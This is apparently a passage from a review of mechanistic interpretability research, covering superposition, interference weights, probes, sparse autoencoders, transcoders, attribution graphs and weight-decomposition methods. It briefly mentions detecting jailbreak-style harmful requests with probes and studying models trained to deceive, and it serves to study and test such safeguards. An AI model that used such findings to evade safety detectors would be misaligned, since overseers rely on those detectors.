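Researchers also disagree about whether networks learn to compute with shared units as well as store features in them. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU units to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. It had a lower loss than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested that the 50 units were computing more than 50 functions. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues found that the training target had also mixed the inputs together, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

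In a third study, which shares a senior author with the other two, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the mixing and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes large errors more, it handled all of them. The network used 5 to 7 of its 50 units for each input, and each unit served 10 to 12 inputs. Networks can therefore learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the task and the loss. These results don't establish how common it is in language models.

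### Large weights that only do harm

Even if researchers found the right features for a network, they might not be able to read the weights between those features. All the features have to pass through the same limited number of dimensions, so unrelated features may end up with strong connections. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these connections *interference weights*. They consider them a central obstacle to moving from explaining a model's behaviour on one example to describing the whole model.

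Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters on English text and code, then rewrote it in terms of *virtual weights*, each of which gives the direct effect of one meaningful part on another. We calculated a virtual weight earlier for the mixed loan network, where the two paths from a missed payment to $h$ added up to 1.

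The transformer's vocabulary has 4,096 tokens, and its residual stream has 256 dimensions. Each token has 256 input weights that add it to the stream and 256 output weights that compute its score as the next token. To get the virtual weight from one token to another, we multiply each of the first token's input weights by the second token's matching output weight and add up the products. This gives about 16.8 million virtual weights from only 2.1 million parameters, so training cannot set each virtual weight independently.

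The researchers did the same for positions in the text and for the attention mechanism, which brings in information from earlier tokens. They also replaced the layer's ordinary units with 4,096 features from a transcoder, a separate network trained to reproduce those units' output using more interpretable parts. Altogether, this produced about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 for every original parameter.

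They then measured two properties of these weights. *Effectiveness* is the size of a weight's effect on the model's predicted probabilities, whether good or bad. For a virtual weight $w$ from one token to another, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2 \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[s^2\,p(1-p)\right]$$

where $s$ is 1 if the first token is the current one and 0 otherwise, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the second token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text. A large weight can have almost no effect if the other parts of the model always keep $p$ close to zero.

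*Helpfulness* is the average change in the loss when the researchers ablate the weight. If the loss rises, the weight was helping. For the same kind of weight, each time the first token occurs, the change is

$$\log\left(1 - p(1 - e^{-w})\right) \;+\; w \ \text{ if the second token really comes next}$$

One example is the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in capitals. After "IN", the model has to predict "E". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is the one to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the second term of the formula never applies. Since $w$ is positive, the first term is always negative, so removing the weight would lower the loss whenever the weight has any effect.

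The large weight from "IN" to "utions" is a by-product of fitting everything into 256 dimensions, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN". Someone who read the model by its largest weights would wrongly conclude that it had learned to continue "IN" with "utions". When Turner and colleagues sorted the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second.

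Large weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to pieces of Chinese characters. Other features were harder to interpret. One responds to line breaks in computer code, but its largest positive inputs came from positions in the text. A second path through the attention mechanism nearly cancelled these inputs, much as the two paths in the mixed loan network partly cancel.

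### How many weights are left to read

If most virtual weights did nothing, researchers could delete them and read the rest. Turner and colleagues removed virtual weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text not used in training. The original model's loss was 3.38, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token equal probability.

| Virtual weights removed | Virtual weights left | Increase in loss |
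|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most of the virtual weights are therefore nearly useless, but the remaining 15% still outnumber the original parameters by about 17 to one. When the researchers kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly as many as the original parameters, the model performed much worse.

A better way of choosing weights would probably not solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% were helpful on average. Even if we count only those whose helpfulness was statistically distinguishable from zero, the estimate for the whole model is tens of millions, far more than its 2.9 million parameters. Many of these weights help very little, but the researchers estimated that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would still take about eight million weights (2.43%). A helpful weight also doesn't usually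 do one clear job, since it typically helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

These numbers come from one very small model, and they depend on the parts chosen to describe it. The transcoder was imperfect, and several of its features were polysemantic. Turner and colleagues suspect that other parts would give a shorter description. For example, if the model treats all French word endings alike, one weight for the whole group could replace many weights for separate tokens.

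A developer also can't edit virtual weights one at a time. To remove the connection from "IN" to "utions", a developer would have to change the weights that put "IN" into the residual stream or those that compute the score for "utions" from it. The first set also affects the scores of the other 4,095 tokens after "IN", and the second also affects the score of "utions" after every other token.

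## Finding features and circuits from a network's activations

Individual weights are hard to read, so most mechanistic research starts with activations, which researchers can record for any input. They look for directions in the activations that correspond to something a person can name, and then for connections between those directions.

### Linear probes

A *linear probe* tests whether a layer carries a property that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher runs the network on examples with and without the property, records the activations $h$ at one layer, and trains a linear model on them:

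$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that turns the score into a probability, and $w$ is the direction that best separates the two groups. In the mixed loan network, for example, a probe could identify exactly who has a guarantor by calculating $0.5\,r_1' - 0.5\,r_2'$.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information. In the same network, a probe can separate applicants with two problems from those with one, even though the network always makes the same decision for both groups. A probe may also detect something that only correlates with the property in the training examples. Probing also only finds properties that someone thought to test for.

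### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) looks for features without labelled examples. It is a separate network that turns each list of activations into a longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d\, a + b_d$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, with its length fixed at 1. In the basic version, training minimises

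$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalizes the use of many features at once.

The second term determines which directions the SAE learns. The earlier layer stores features A, B and C in two units, as directions 120 degrees apart. An SAE could rebuild every activation from these three true directions or from four others, a positive and a negative one for each unit. When only B is present, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding them from the unit directions requires values of 0.5 and 0.87, for a penalty of $1.37\lambda$, while B's direction requires a single value of 1, for a penalty of $\lambda$. When A and B occur together, the true directions have the larger penalty ($2\lambda$ against $1.37\lambda$), so the penalty favors the true features only if they usually occur apart.

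Researchers then label each feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They can't check these features against a language model's true features, because nobody knows what those are. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features, so an SAE can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

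### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in the network. Tracing how features at one layer produce features at the next would mean following them through the ordinary units in between. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) points out that a single SAE feature typically combines a very large number of these units, each with its own nonlinear function. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the whole layer, from input to output, with a wider set of features, few of which are active at once. The direct effect of one feature on a later one is then a fixed weight multiplied by the first feature's activation. On language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders were at least as sparse, faithful and interpretable as SAEs.

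Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a *cross-layer transcoder*, whose features can contribute to the output of their own layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ approximates the output of that layer's ordinary units. JumpReLU returns its input when that input exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared errors of all the layers plus a sparsity penalty.

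Some learned features are too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No feature was active on all twelve, and larger transcoders had even more specialised features.

A transcoder can also reproduce a layer perfectly while computing its output differently. The readable loan network has a unit $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{missed} + \text{debt} - 2 \times \text{guarantor})$. A transcoder could replace it with two features:

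$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{missed} - \text{guarantor}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{debt} - \text{guarantor})$$

The two formulas agree in all eight cases. The features are easier to read than the original unit because they match the two minimal reasons for refusal, but the network doesn't compute these reasons separately. If the lender started recording partial guarantees, an applicant with a missed payment, low debt and a guarantor for 40% of the loan would score 0.2 on the original unit and 0.6 on the transcoder. The threshold for refusal is 0.5, so the network would approve the loan and the transcoder would refuse it.

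### One attribution graph, from prompt to intervention

An *attribution graph* traces how a model produced one output from one prompt. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised an association between Dallas and Austin.

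They first ran the model on the prompt and recorded which transcoder features were active. They fixed the model's attention patterns at their values for this prompt. These patterns determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier ones. Wherever the transcoder's output differed from the model's, they added the difference as an *error node*. The rewritten model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt.

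Next they calculated the edges of the graph. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the virtual weight between them on this prompt. For a loan applicant with a missed payment and a guarantor, the edges into $h$ would be 1 and −2. The graph for a real prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers removed the parts that contributed least to the output and grouped similar features by hand.

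In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers called "say a capital". Texas and "say a capital" together activate "say Austin". The model used both this two-step route and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

The graph describes the rewritten model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in the original model. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the "say a capital" features, and the model output other state capitals. Inhibiting the "say a capital" features produced completions that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model output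 "Sacramento".

The researchers had chosen the labels and groups before they measured these effects. The way they hold the layers fixed during an intervention makes some of the agreement inside the model automatic, so they give more weight to changes in the output. The change to Sacramento is good evidence that the model's answer here depends on a representation of the state.

### What the graphs leave out

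Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs give "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they estimate that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms in the model.

Without the error nodes, the transcoder is a much poorer substitute. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the ordinary units of a small 18-layer language model with the 10 million features of their largest transcoder for that model. On prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the replacement model chose the same next token only half the time. The transcoder's normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

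Error nodes affect other parts of the graph, but the graph does not explain them. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, scrambling the spelling of the request, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal.

The graphs also don't show why the model attends to particular tokens. In one example, the model answers a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended by choosing "B", the option for 1945. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the model makes that choice through its attention patterns, which the researchers held fixed.

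Inactive features are missing too, even when their inactivity explains the output. The loan applicant with a missed payment and a guarantor gets the loan because the guarantor keeps $h$ at zero, but a graph of active features would leave out $h$. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model makes up an answer about someone, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, and they have to add those features to the graph themselves.

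Even a correct graph takes work to understand, since a pruned one often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The feature labels can also be wrong. When the researchers plotted each feature's activation on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, they found several mistakes in labels based only on examples of text. For instance, they had thought one feature responded to sums ending in 5, when it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

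To test the graphs more generally, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to the rewritten model and the original. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for suggesting hypotheses about nearby features than for describing a long chain of steps.

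### Comparisons with simple probes

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs, despite describing activations imperfectly, are useful for detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. They trained detectors on activations from layer 20 of Google's Gemma 2 9B model, using 4,046 prompts, and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets. The test prompts included unfamiliar jailbreaks (wording intended to get around a model's safety training) and harmless tasks applied to harmful-looking text, such as finding synonyms for its key words.

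An ordinary linear probe did better on the new prompts than detectors built from SAE features. This was unexpected, because a detector based on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and above 0.999 on the new prompts. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A detector with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

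Part of the problem was that the SAE lost information. A linear probe trained on the SAE's rebuilt activations scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the new prompts than one trained on the originals. Also, "harmful intent" may not correspond to a small number of concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help much.

SAEs did help the researchers find a flaw in their data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless prompts, because only the harmless training set contained questions. The researchers corrected the flaw before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too, and they acknowledge that this slightly biased the test against SAEs.

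In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) tested SAEs under harder conditions, including scarce data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels and changes in the type of input. SAEs sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods gave no consistent improvement. Simpler methods could also find flaws in the data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong enough alternative.

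Smith and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which SAEs had a small advantage at detecting biology-related misuse when the detector used each feature's highest value in the prompt. But Kantamneni and Engels found that this approach did not systematically beat probes that use attention to combine information from the whole prompt.

These experiments are strong evidence against using SAEs to detect a known property when labelled examples are available. They are weaker evidence about whether SAEs can find properties that nobody has labelled, which is what they were designed for. The question-mark feature is a small example of an SAE doing this, although another method might have found it too.

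### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published results on larger Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, assigns a direction to each token in the model's vocabulary instead of learning a set of features. Each direction is based on how activations along it affect how likely the model is to produce that token, now or later.

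For each layer $\ell$, the researchers calculate how a small change in the residual stream $h_\ell$ at position $t$ changes the final layer at the same position and every later position $t'$. They average this over 1,000 prompts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

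$W_U$ is the model's final weight matrix, norm rescales the activations, and softmax turns the resulting token scores into probabilities. This gives a ranked list of words for any layer and position. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list in the middle layers includes "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activations' components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

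The researchers repeated this kind of exchange on 50 two-step questions. The answer changed as intended in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Combinations of a few of these word directions never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in the activations, but they had a disproportionate effect on the answers. In a separate test on 90 questions, they found each intermediate concept's representation without the lens and split it into a part made of word directions and a much larger remainder. Exchanging the first part changed the answer in 61% of trials, while exchanging the remainder changed it in 28%.

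Much of the model's processing does not depend on these directions. When the researchers swapped the "Spanish" direction for the "French" one as the model processed a Spanish passage, its answers identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Removing the ten most active word directions across many layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to near zero but barely changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests.

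This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, because the interventions changed the model's answers in specific, predictable ways. It also comes from models that people use in practice. Most of the evidence comes from the company that makes these models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model. The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is largely unreadable in the first third of the layers.

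### Whether full reverse engineering is the right goal

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in May 2025 that trying to completely reverse engineer large models is misguided. They regard these models as complex systems, which scientists usually study through large-scale patterns instead of part by part. They doubt that anyone could compress such a model into an explanation short enough for a person to understand. They prefer research that starts with high-level representations and works down to smaller parts only where necessary.

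This objection is serious even for Turner and colleagues' tiny transformer. A person looking at one virtual weight per second for eight hours a day would need about nine months to see the eight million that help the model most, and production models are far larger.

Smith and colleagues reached a related conclusion from their own results. They doubt that current SAEs find a model's true concepts, and they aren't sure that such concepts exist. They reduced their basic research on SAEs and turned to narrower questions, such as how two versions of a model differ, or what happens inside models deliberately trained to deceive. They also want researchers to test methods on tasks that can be described without mentioning interpretability. They still expect SAEs to be useful for exploring mysterious failures, and they support work on the known flaws of SAEs.

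The best argument for continuing to use these methods is that they can reveal things nobody expected. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line. The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, and suppressing them there changed the probabilities of the final word. They found such features in about half of the poems they studied. Researchers could have found this with a linear probe only if they had already suspected that the model planned its rhymes.

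Supporters also compare the field to biology. In a joint project on Neuronpedia that extended the work on attribution graphs, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations describe models as systems whose mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. Biologists have learned a great deal without a complete description of any organism, so the comparison is a better argument for partial accounts than for full reverse engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is persuasive against full reverse engineering, but less so against a limited claim such as "this answer depends on Texas", which researchers can test by replacing Texas with California.

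### What remains unexplained about the weights

All these methods describe what a network represents more fully than they describe how its weights compute it. A transcoder uses its own weights rather than the model's. Researchers can push the model's activations along the directions of the Texas features while it runs, but those features don't identify which of the model's weights record that Dallas is in Texas.

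An attribution graph also applies to only one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues looked for connections between features that hold on all prompts, but found interference weights like the one from "IN" to "utions". Many more of the connections made sense when they counted pairs of features that are often active together more heavily. But the adjusted connections depend on the text as well as the model's weights. The adjustment also misses cases where one feature consistently keeps another inactive, because the two are never active together. They had more success with addition, a narrow task where most of the connections between the relevant features were interpretable.

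The Jacobian lens calculates a direction's average effect through all the later layers at once, so it doesn't identify which weights are responsible. Gurnee and colleagues did find one general pattern in the weights. In the middle layers, the next layer's units amplify word directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. This suggests that the network uses these directions widely, but it doesn't show what the network does with any particular one. Parameter decomposition addresses this gap by dividing up the weights themselves.

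## Splitting a network's weights into components

Parameter decomposition rewrites each of a network's weight matrices as a sum of simpler matrices. We can do this by hand for the mixed loan network, whose first matrix turns three facts about an applicant into two mixed units:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

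The columns on the left stand for a missed payment, high debt and a guarantor, and the rows stand for $r_1'$ and $r_2'$. Each piece on the right is a *rank-one* matrix, which computes a single value from the inputs and writes it in a single direction. The first piece computes the number of problems and adds it to both units. The second takes the guarantor value, adds it to one unit and subtracts it from the other. The weights are unchanged, but each piece has one meaning even though neither unit does.

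We could also split the same matrix in other ways. With one piece per row, for example, each piece would mix all three facts. For an applicant with a missed payment, low debt and no guarantor, the network would need both row pieces, but it needs only the first of the pieces above. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for pieces that add up to the original weights, with as few as possible needed on any one input.

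### When the network needs a piece

For a weight matrix $W$, the decomposition and its adjustable version are

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\, U_c V_c^{\top}$$

where $V_c$ is the direction that piece $c$ reads and $U_c$ is the direction it writes. There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, so the pieces can separate features in superposition. The number $m_c$, called a mask, sets the strength of each piece. A mask of 1 leaves the piece whole, and a mask of 0 ablates it.

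For each input, every piece has a *causal importance* $g_c$ between 0 and 1. The network's output should stay almost the same when we multiply each piece by any mask between its $g_c$ and 1. If a piece's importance is 0, we should be able to remove it completely, partly or not at all, however much we remove of the other unimportant pieces.

For a loan applicant with a missed payment, high debt and a guarantor, the network with masks $m_1$ and $m_2$ on its two pieces computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(2m_1 - 2m_2)$. This is 0 when both pieces are whole and when both are removed, so testing only these two settings might suggest that neither piece matters. But removing only the guarantor piece raises $h$ to 2, and the lender refuses the loan. The guarantor piece therefore has an importance of 1 for this applicant, and the other piece has an importance of 0. For an applicant with one problem and a guarantor,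 $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(m_1 - 2m_2)$ stays at 0 as long as the guarantor piece keeps at least half its strength, so that piece's importance is 0.5.

### From APD to VPD

Braun and colleagues introduced the approach in 2025 with attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each APD component was as large as the whole network. The method used gradients to estimate how much each component mattered for an input, kept a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones, and trained them to reproduce the network's output.

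Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, argue that APD needs a lot of memory, works only if the researcher guesses roughly how many components each input requires, and relies on gradients, which are often poor estimates of causal importance. Their method, SPD, splits the weights into rank-one pieces and trains small extra networks to predict the causal importance of each piece. During training, it draws each piece's mask at random between the predicted importance and 1, and penalizes any change in the output. SPD recovered the known mechanisms of all the small artificial networks from the APD paper, and of two harder ones that APD struggled with.

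Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied SPD to the language model GPT-2-small using only two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf. They found 96 active pieces, one of which was active only on "Woods". When they suppressed that piece's direction, the model became much less likely to predict "golf", but it could still name Tiger Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete.

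Random masks rarely hit on the most damaging combination of removals. In May 2026, researchers at the AI company Goodfire and their collaborators published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for such combinations. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, train the pieces and the importance network together on a weighted sum of five terms:

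| Term | Quantity it penalizes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Change in output under the most damaging masks found | Make unimportant pieces removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Change in output under random masks | The same, for typical combinations |
| Importance minimality | $\sum g^p$ over all pieces and tokens | Use few pieces per token |
| Frequency minimality | $\sum_c F_c \log_2(1 + F_c)$, where $F_c$ is the sum of $g_c^p$ over the tokens | Keep unrelated jobs in separate pieces |
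| Remainder size | Squared difference between $W$ and the sum of the pieces | Make the pieces add up to the original weights |

The power $p$ is a positive number that the researchers choose. VPD finds damaging masks by repeatedly adjusting them in whatever direction changes the output most. It also treats the remainder, the part of $W$ that the pieces miss, as an extra piece with an importance of 0, so the network should work with or without it.

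The fourth term is necessary because the sum of two unrelated rank-one pieces can have rank one. Suppose one piece does two jobs, each important on four tokens. The total importance is 8 whether or not we split the piece, so the third term stays the same. Splitting it into one piece per job lowers the fourth term from $8\log_2 9 \approx 25.4$ to $2 \times 4\log_2 5 \approx 18.6$. Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that this or any of their other terms is the best choice.

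### Decomposing a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed its 24 internal weight matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the matrices that turn tokens into activations and back. They allowed for 38,912 pieces, and training left 9,972 in use. On average, the importance network marked 205 of these, about 2%, as important at each token position.

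They then replaced the original weights with the pieces, leaving out the remainder, and measured the loss on new text. They compared each result with the original model's loss at earlier points in training. A decomposition that recovers 10% of the pretraining compute predicts text about as well as the original model did a tenth of the way through training.

| Pieces used | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
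|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces, whole | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importances used as masks | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the pieces reproduce the model almost perfectly, as they should if they add up to its weights. The fourth row is a better test of whether a few pieces are enough for each token. There, the loss rises by only 0.23, but most of the original training went into lowering the loss by about that much. For comparison, the researchers cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that, when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, raised the loss to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They warn that this comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

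The adversarial test went less well. It measures the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0 if they are identical.

| Steps spent searching for damaging masks | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

After 160 steps, the damaged model is far worse than one that gives all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability, which would have a divergence of at most 10.8. The search can weaken pieces only as far as the importance network allows, so this damage means the decomposition doesn't meet its own requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Random removals do much less harm.

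Bushnaq and colleagues expect that much greater robustness is achievable, but reply that complete robustness might not be desirable, because a search can add up small amounts of interference from parts of the network that an input doesn't use. They suggest requiring robustness only to removals that someone would realistically make. This standard is reasonable for someone planning a particular edit, but meeting it gives less support to the claim that the pieces are the network's real mechanisms.

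### Attention spread over several heads

An attention layer sets its attention pattern using attention scores, each calculated by multiplying a *query* from the current position by a *key* from an earlier position. In this model, each layer does this separately in six *heads*. A single behaviour may be spread over several heads, although researchers often study one at a time.

In the model's second layer, one head gives most of its attention to the previous token. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, which were important on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, respectively. Both pieces had their largest weights in that head but also substantial weights in others. Each attention score is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key pieces, so the researchers could calculate this pair's contribution in every head. In that head and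 several others, the contribution was greatest for recent tokens.

They tested this by ablating the query pieces one at a time. Attention to recent tokens showed a large drop only when they ablated this piece. Removing the pair's contribution eliminated this attention in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong, so studying only the main head would have missed part of the computation.

The same query piece also pairs with a second key piece, which matters mainly on punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at different distances in different heads.

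### How many pieces one prediction needs

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* also examines the prompt "The princess lost", after which the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction. They found six when their only test was to remove all the other pieces at once. Four carry the subject's female gender from "princess" to the next position, and two respond to the verb "lost" by making a pronoun more likely.

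This explanation is short and sensible, and with the six pieces alone the probability of "her" rises to 0.895. But when the researchers searched for the most damaging masks on the other pieces, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces can produce the right answer, but they don't suppress the parts of the network that favour other words. A search that took damaging masks into account kept 150 pieces, and with those the worst-case probability was 0.443.

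The researchers suspect that many published circuits have the same flaw, because most circuit-finding methods do not test for damaging combinations. The larger set is better evidence of what the prediction depends on, but the researchers did not try to understand all 150 pieces.

### The emoticon edit

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether they could change the model's behaviour by editing one piece, using its predictions for emoticons such as ":)" and "=(". In the third layer they found six pieces that respond to the first character of an emoticon but hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. They predicted that redirecting the output of one of these pieces would turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o".

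They left the piece's read direction unchanged and replaced its write direction with a multiple of the direction that represents "o" in the model's output. If $U$ is the old write direction and $U_{\text{new}}$ the new one, the edited matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W + (U_{\text{new}} - U)V^{\top}$$

The edit worked as predicted and required no training. A larger multiple made the model more likely to predict "o". The researchers checked for side effects by measuring how much the model's predictions changed on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon, and on text where the piece was unimportant.

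They compared the manual edit with LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to a weight matrix. They used LoRA to train the model to predict "o" after the first character of an emoticon and to leave its other predictions alone. With ten training examples, LoRA had smaller side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but larger ones in the rest of the text. With 947 examples, it did better on both measures. The manual edit may have done worse because the fourth layer also processes the piece's new output before the model makes its prediction.

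Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes such edits as "brain surgery" but acknowledges that fine-tuning still performs better. The researchers chose emoticons because a few pieces seemed to deal only with them, so the paper calls the example "cherry picked". The example is good evidence that they understood what this piece does, but little evidence of how often a developer will find a suitable piece for a behaviour that needs correcting.

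### Comparison with transcoders

Transcoders imitate a layer using a new set of weights, while VPD divides up the existing ones. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the ordinary units in all four layers with the output of transcoders, or with the important VPD pieces, and compared how much the loss rose. For a given number of active parts, the loss rose less with VPD under three ways of counting those parts, including by the number of parameters they contained.

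However, the training methods favoured VPD. It learns to reproduce the whole model's output, which is close to what the test measures, whereas transcoders usually learn to reproduce each layer's activations. When the researchers trained and tested the methods on the same range of objectives, VPD no longer had a clear lead. They still prefer VPD because the transcoders did poorly on objectives they weren't trained on.

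To compare interpretability, the researchers gave a language model a set of inputs that activated the same piece or feature, plus one input that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD did about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, but only when they ignored importances below 0.1.

VPD had a clearer advantage over transcoders in avoiding overly narrow parts. When the researchers increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. A VPD piece that is important for only one kind of sentence must do no harm when its mask is switched on elsewhere, so the method can't simply add a special piece for every context.

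### Decomposing only part of a model

Fully decomposing a large model would take an enormous amount of computation. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026, ICML workshop) decomposes only the parts of the weights that a model uses on chosen inputs. For each weight matrix, one unrestricted catch-all matrix holds everything else. Training alternates between the chosen inputs, where the components must work without the catch-all, and ordinary text, where the catch-all is always available.

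Including ordinary text in the training keeps the pieces from having arbitrary effects on other inputs. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained on the chosen prompts alone, much as Christensen and Smith had done, the pieces reproduced the model's answers on those prompts, but removing any of them seriously disrupted the model's predictions on other text.

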